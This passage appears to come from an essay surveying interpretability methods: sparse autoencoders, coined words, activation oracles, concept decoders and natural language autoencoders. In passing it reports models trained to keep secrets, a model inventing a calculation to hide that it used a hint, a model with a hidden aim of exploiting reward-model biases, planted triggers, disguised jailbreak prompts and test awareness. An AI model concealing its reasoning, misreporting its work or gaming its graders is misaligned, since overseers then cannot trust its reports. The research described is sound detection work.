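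These results make it more likely that at least some features belong to the model and not to the tool. But the proof assumes that activations are sums of a few directions, an assumption that critics of autoencoders doubt. A good overall fit also doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the stable features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that autoencoders trained on 1 per cent of the usual data rebuilt activations almost as well as fully trained ones. In one case, though, only 2 per cent of the features closely matched those of the fully trained autoencoder. That share rose to 29 per cent when the autoencoder was trained on 10 per cent of the data.

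Stability also doesn't show that a label is correct. Researchers could find the feature for pleasant words in every run and mislabel it "satisfied customer" each time. And a feature that matters greatly in a rare situation may do little on ordinary text, so an average over ordinary text would hardly reflect its importance.

### Explanatory optimism

All these methods assume that there is something for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a strong and a weak version of this assumption. The *strong principle of explanatory optimism* is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable intelligence, and the *weak principle* is that they can understand most of it. A suitable intelligence contains knowledge of how things work and belongs to some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define. People may take as long as they need and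 use notes, tools and good explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's field needs at least the weak principle to be true, but they prove neither.

They compare the idea to the universality of computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and the physicist David Deutsch has argued that human understanding is universal in a similar way. The comparison is suggestive, but a person could work through every multiplication in the vault's predictor and, like Dennett's Martians, never learn that the diamond was gone.

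A better argument comes from the record of mathematics and physics. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a simulation in which billiard balls turn out to favour one side of the table, and a search method that works 99 per cent of the time when someone expected 1 per cent. He writes that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the mechanism well enough to predict the result. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle". Christiano thinks that neural networks are far more complex than these examples but not different in kind, and that good explanations of them very likely exist.

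Christiano is less confident that anyone can find those explanations. ARC is betting that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and he puts the chance that this is right below 50 per cent. People discovered and explained the billiard-ball kind of phenomenon by hand, whereas training finds far more complicated ones automatically. ARC hopes to find the explanations automatically too. If that works, a computer could use an explanation to predict a model's behaviour without any person understanding it, so ARC's plan could succeed even if explanatory optimism is false.

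The best argument against optimism is that training selects networks for how well they perform, regardless of whether people can understand them. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this in the 2021 report with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A more powerful successor that only predicts shapes might cost much less to train than one that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. Biology might then advance mainly through networks that predict well but nobody understands.

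People might be able to understand every concept in such a network and still not understand the whole. Suppose its behaviour depends on 100 million small regularities, each of which takes one sentence to explain. Someone who read a sentence every five seconds for eight hours a day would need nearly 48 years to finish. A thousand readers could divide the work and finish in under three weeks, but none of them would know how the parts fit together. The regularities may have enough in common for a good theory to replace millions of them with a few general rules, as has often happened in science. Whether this will happen with networks is an empirical question that the work on autoencoders hasn't settled.

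The difference between "most" and "everything" matters to someone checking a machine's aims. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that one could measure "most" by the share of variation in a network's behaviour that an explanation accounts for. An explanation could correctly predict 99.9 per cent of the bridge-repairing machine's classifications and still leave out the ten states in which the machine covers a crack with sealant. The weak principle would help the inspectors only if "important" meant important in its consequences, and they would then have to know which rare situations to examine. Even under the strong principle, the vault's owner wouldn't know which reporter to believe, because people can understand the human simulator's answers as easily as the translator's.

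## Methods for reading concepts that have no human name

Researchers usually label features with existing words, but sometimes none fits. One remedy is to coin a word, as Hewitt and colleagues do by adding an entry to a language model's vocabulary. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every word or piece of a word it can read. The researchers add an embedding for the new word, freeze the rest of the model, and adjust the new numbers until the word has the effect they want.

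They specify that effect with pairs of responses. Each training example has a prompt x that contains the new word w, a preferred response c and a rejected response r. Training looks for the embedding E_w that minimises the average of

L(x, c, r)

where the loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to give c and less likely to give r. Since nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

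### Length, diversity and "good"

Two of the first new words were used to teach Gemma, a small Google model, the human concept of a required length. When the prompt said to "ensure" that the response has 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000, Gemma never complied on the test questions. With a trained word in place of "ensure", many more of its responses had the right length.

Another word stood for variety. The researchers trained it on pairs of answers from a stronger model, with the new answer preferred and the previous one rejected. They then tested it by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the correct number within 40 tries more than 99 per cent of the time. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20 per cent chance. With the word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and it needed far fewer tries.

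The third word was meant to carry a concept from the machine to people. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers. The researchers then trained a new word, "good" marked as the machine's, by preferring the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely good" in this sense, and refused when asked for one that was "extremely not good", although no training example had used the word with "not". Gemma had often given refusals its lowest scores. Over 50 samples of each kind, it scored the "extremely good" responses 3.8 out of 5 on average and the "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

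The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4. Everything people learned about Gemma's standard came from reading the responses and describing them in English as effusive or as refusals. The new word was useful for producing examples on demand, but it did not explain what the examples had in common.

### Asking a model what its new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained a new word for each of seven simple concepts, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, using 2,100 examples for each. They then asked the model, Gemma, for synonyms of each word or for a description of the responses it calls for. Gemma could often describe what a word meant, even though it had never seen a description of it. For example, it said that responses of the "wrong answer" type show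 "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

A model could make such a description up. The researchers therefore used a *plug-in evaluation*. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and tested whether it had the same effect. The score is how far the prompt moves Gemma's behaviour from its usual state towards the training examples, as a fraction of the gap between the two.

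| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did well, but a stronger model, Gemini, helped produce them by condensing Gemma's answers to a dozen questions into one prompt. Those answers could themselves show the behaviour, so Gemini may have based the descriptions on how Gemma answered. The researchers suspect this happened with the word that stood for using "like".

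In an informal trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word it had been trained to associate with single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms* because they seem unrelated to human readers but have similar effects on models.

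Some of the other synonyms seem to reflect where training started more than what the new word came to do. For the short-answer word, training started from the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". For the word that produces "like", training started from "single", and the synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which closed more than 5 per cent of the gap.

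"Lack" is harder to explain away, since it also worked on a second model. But Google makes both models, so the result may not hold for other companies' models. Brevity is also a human idea, and only its link to the word "lack" is strange, so the result isn't evidence of a foreign concept. A person who reads a model's words in their usual sense can therefore be misled even when every concept is familiar.

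### Whether existing words are enough

One objection to coining new words for machine concepts is that people can combine existing words into a longer description, and if they can't describe something, a new label won't help them understand it. Hewitt and colleagues grant that a description may always be possible but expect it to be long and awkward. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

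The reply shows that words are convenient, which is consistent with the objection. The plug-in results somewhat support the objection, since on average long descriptions worked nearly as well as new words. But the researchers had created the seven concepts by giving a model instructions in English, so an adequate description existed from the start.

A better test is a concept that nobody knows how to put into words. One concept in the follow-up study comes close. It covers responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference response. This property is easy to define but hard to recognise by reading a response. Gemma produced such responses 28 per cent of the time when the prompt contained five examples, and 67 per cent of the time when it contained a trained word instead. The word also worked in combination with new words for "short" and "containing more numbers".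 On requests for all three properties, the new words scored 0.48 out of 1 and the examples scored 0.39.

So a new word can teach a model a property that a few examples don't convey. People who use the word are still like someone who can ask for "gloobish" things and get them without knowing what "gloobish" means. When Gemma was asked only for responses to which Gemini assigns high probability, 63 per cent of them also counted as short, so brevity may be part of what the word conveys. People would have to work out the rest from cases.

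### Asking questions about activations

A new word reveals something about a model's behaviour, but researchers often want to know what the model represents at a particular moment. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one from a copy of the model they want to study. They put placeholders in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as whether the text was positive. At each placeholder they add an activation v from the studied model to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same size:

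h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracles were trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others were exercises in predicting the words just before or after those that produced the activations.

The hardest tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. Each of 20 models hinted at a word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. When asked directly for the word, the oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that followed a hidden instruction, it scored 59 per cent against 52. These results are impressive for an oracle that had not been trained on activations from such models, but it still got most of the secret words wrong. It also gave answers when it had little evidence, because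 nobody had trained it to express doubt.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be false, and that asking for more detail produced confident fabrications. Many apparent successes could also be explained more simply by *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and answers from that text, as any reader could. The secret-word test avoids this problem because the word appears nowhere in the text.

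Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to force oracles to rely on more than the text. They split a model's written reasoning in two and asked the oracle about the second part, choosing questions that the first part's activations might answer but its words wouldn't. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Its answers became more specific, though the researchers call the gain in capability marginal.

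They also found an easy way to discard unreliable guesses. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only the cases in which at least eight answers agreed, 94.3 per cent of those answers were right, but this discarded about four cases in five. Agreement is a good sign that an answer is right when the true answer is an English word, but if the concept has no English word, all ten samples might give the nearest one.

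### Predicting behaviour through a short list

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) puts a readable step between the activations and the answer. At each point in the text, an encoder passes on only the 16 strongest of its 32,768 directions. A decoder, another language model, is trained first to predict the next text from those 16 and later to answer questions. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select directions to suit the answer.

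As with a sparse autoencoder, a program puts the encoder's directions into human words only afterwards, so the encoder could pick out a category that people lack. Some of the descriptions are odd. When a system prompt implied that the user was male, two of the relevant concepts had descriptions about the name "Luis" and the text "Jeff" in names and places. The encoder may have no single concept for men, or the descriptions may be poor, and we can't tell which from the descriptions alone.

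One test gave a model the answer to a hard question about prime numbers, described as a top-secret shortcut. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to invent a clever calculation, while the decoder often revealed the hint. Another test used disguised prompts to trick the model into giving dangerous instructions. When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50 per cent of the time, compared with less than 30 per cent for the other methods. For a different disguise, removing the decoder's 16-concept limit more than tripled its success, so the limit had excluded important information.

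The model refused 50 harmful requests and usually cited the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. But that description also covered full stops, formal contexts and future events, so the concept could be active for reasons other than a fear of lawsuits. A stronger test would be to suppress the concept and see whether the refusals change.

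There is such evidence for a different mistake the model often made, judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. When asked what else the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30 per cent of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90 per cent of cases. Other researchers had already shown that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error. As a date, 9/11 does come after 9/9, so the reading also explains why the model judged 9.11 to be the larger number.

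### Rebuilding activations from a description

Oracles and decoders need someone to think of a question. A natural language autoencoder does not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one model, the *verbaliser*, to turn an activation h into a short English text, and another, the *reconstructor*, to turn that text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards texts from which the reconstructor can recover h. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

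1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. On three Claude models the method reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the answer began, which led researchers to training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In a separate experiment, Claude was writing a couplet and had apparently settled on "rabbit" as a rhyme. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

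The same descriptions contain many false statements. For Opus 4.6, claims about a text's theme were right 64 per cent of the time, but claims about particular names or details were right only about a quarter of the time. True claims tend to recur at neighbouring points in the text, so the researchers looked for repeated themes in the descriptions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Chen's remedy, training on the whole range of activations that a description could fit, kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in false details.

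*How robust are natural language autoencoders* showed that a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder's descriptions are accurate. Both halves of the autoencoder normally first learn from summaries that Claude writes. The experimenters had Claude write false statements about each text instead. After full training on a small model, this autoencoder scored 0.68 for reconstruction, almost as high as the 0.70 of one that began with the usual summaries. Only 0.7 per cent of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the other. One likely reason for the high score is that even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and that word carries much of the information the reconstructor needs.

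Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. Reconstruction tests only whether the sentence identifies the activation.

### Whether human words can report a concept that has none

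In principle, words can describe at least many unfamiliar concepts, even those with no name. English has no word for "coin or brass button", but the phrase is short and exact. A method that writes whole sentences can therefore describe far more concepts than one that picks a label. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) takes an intermediate approach. It scores phrases of several tokens against an activation, but the right phrase has to be among the candidates.

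Existing tests don't show whether these methods can read concepts that have no human name. Researchers need to know the right answer to score a test, so they choose secrets that have names, such as a word, a user's gender, or a hidden instruction. In one case, an autoencoder helped uncover an altered Claude model's hidden aim, which was to exploit the known biases of a system that scores responses. Even that aim came from documents written in English. Researchers could instead train a model to act on an invented category that has no name, give the method the model's activations, and see whether anyone can use the resulting description to sort new objects correctly.

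Activation oracles may misreport concepts that have no human name, because an oracle that must answer will tend to offer the closest familiar word. An oracle's failure to name a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes fine-tuned oracles that confidently failed to name a particular concept, although a simple classifier could still find it inside them and the original oracle could still name it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that a model with a planted trigger may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other tools can detect it.

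Autoencoders face a more direct conflict between reconstruction and readability. The reconstruction score doesn't require English, and a verbaliser free to invent its own code might describe an unnamed concept very efficiently. In early runs without Claude's summaries, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while their scores rose. The summaries and a penalty for straying from their style keep the text readable, but they may also steer it away from concepts that English expresses badly. The 20 to 40 per cent of variation that the descriptions miss could include such concepts, but it could equally be noise or detail that didn't fit the length limit.

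New words might help. Researchers could give a verbaliser a few words with no set meaning, let it use them freely, and collect the activations it describes with each one. That would at least show people where English lacks a word.

### When the words in written reasoning drift

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read it to learn what a model is trying to do. But the words don't always have their usual meaning. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 contained words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" in places where an English speaker wouldn't use them.

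Such a word might have a steady meaning for the model, as "lack" seems to have for Gemma, or it might be a habit with no effect on the answer. Researchers could adapt the plug-in evaluation to find out. They could replace the odd word with a proposed English equivalent, or delete it, and let the model continue. If neither change affects the model's decision, the word was probably filler. If only deleting it changes the decision, the proposed equivalent is probably close.

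The autoencoders show on a small scale how drift can arise. Their writing got steadily worse during training because the main reward was for reconstruction, not good prose. But when researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information lay mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words. A reader who notices bad writing therefore shouldn't assume that the model has developed a private code.

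### Teaching machines our concepts first

People could try to teach a machine human concepts instead of learning the machine's. In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Bruna and colleagues argue that this has to come before any attempt to give machines human values, because people express their values in human concepts.

A machine can observe a person's behaviour correctly and reason correctly about it, yet infer the wrong preference because it assumes the wrong concept. Suppose a tourist walks ten minutes around a block to reach a museum, although a courtyard offers a two-minute short cut. A machine that classes the courtyard as a public path concludes that the tourist likes walking, but the tourist thought the courtyard was private and would gladly have saved the time. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2023) analyses this kind of error mathematically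 and proposes that machines infer a person's concepts and values together. Its experiments suggest that people do this when they interpret one another.

The proposal makes a machine better at understanding people, but does not guarantee that the machine will use their concepts in its own choices. An anthropologist can similarly predict accusations of witchcraft without using the concept of witchcraft to make decisions.

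It is unclear how sharing human concepts would affect a machine's performance. Vision models retrained on human similarity judgements did better on unfamiliar images, so it may sometimes help. Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in *Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2023), compared 491 vision models and found that both the most and the least human-like learned better from a few examples than those in between. A machine can apparently also do well with concepts very unlike human ones, and a developer who cares only about results may have no reason to prefer the human ones. A chess program confined to grandmasters' principles would presumably have missed the plans that grandmasters later learned from AlphaZero.

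A less demanding aim is to make a machine's concepts easier to read without making them human. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) changes the model being studied so that its activations are easier to decode, and measures the extra error the model makes in predicting text, which it calls a "tax". Measuring the loss in performance this way would also be useful for concept alignment, where the argument is mostly about how large that loss would be.

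### Checking a reading

Researchers can test a reading of a machine's concept, whatever method produced it, by checking whether it predicts what the machine does in new cases. Predicting the effect of an intervention is a stricter test than predicting behavior on ordinary inputs. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a Claude model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found a feature that they read as "Texas". If the reading was right, replacing it with "California" should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento, and it did.

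The result of an intervention can still fit several interpretations. Autoencoder descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 often mention that it is being tested, even when the model doesn't write this itself. They mention it less often when researchers make the test look more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method can detect Claude's unspoken suspicion. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracked how artificial the prompt looked would change in the same way.

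To tell these readings apart, researchers need cases where the two readings predict different things. One such case is a student who pastes in an exam question with its lettered options, which is a real request that looks like a test. Another is a test built from real users' messages, which looks like ordinary work. If the state follows how the prompt looks in both cases, "artificial" is the better reading. If Claude has other evidence of what is going on and the state follows that evidence, "I am being tested" fits better.

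The same approach works for a concept without a name, as long as people can tell when their own word applies. Suppose an internal state and a human word agree on 9,800 of 10,000 inputs. A random sample of 100 will contain about two of the disagreements, but a computer that compares the state with people's labels can list all 200. Suppose too that the machine's behaviour follows the state in 180 of those cases and the word in the other 20, and that both predict it correctly everywhere else. On the disputed inputs, the state predicts the behaviour 90 per cent of the time and the word 10 per cent, but across all inputs the gap shrinks to 99.8 per cent against 98.2.

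Researchers could then show people 100 of the disputed inputs and ask them to predict the machine's behaviour on the rest, as the grandmasters tried new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions. People who succeed have learned the machine's concept, whether or not they have a word for it. If nobody succeeds, a program could still use the state to warn people when the human word is about to mislead them. These methods don't help when people can't tell whether their own word applies, as when the vault's owner sees a diamond on the screen and labels the scene "safe".
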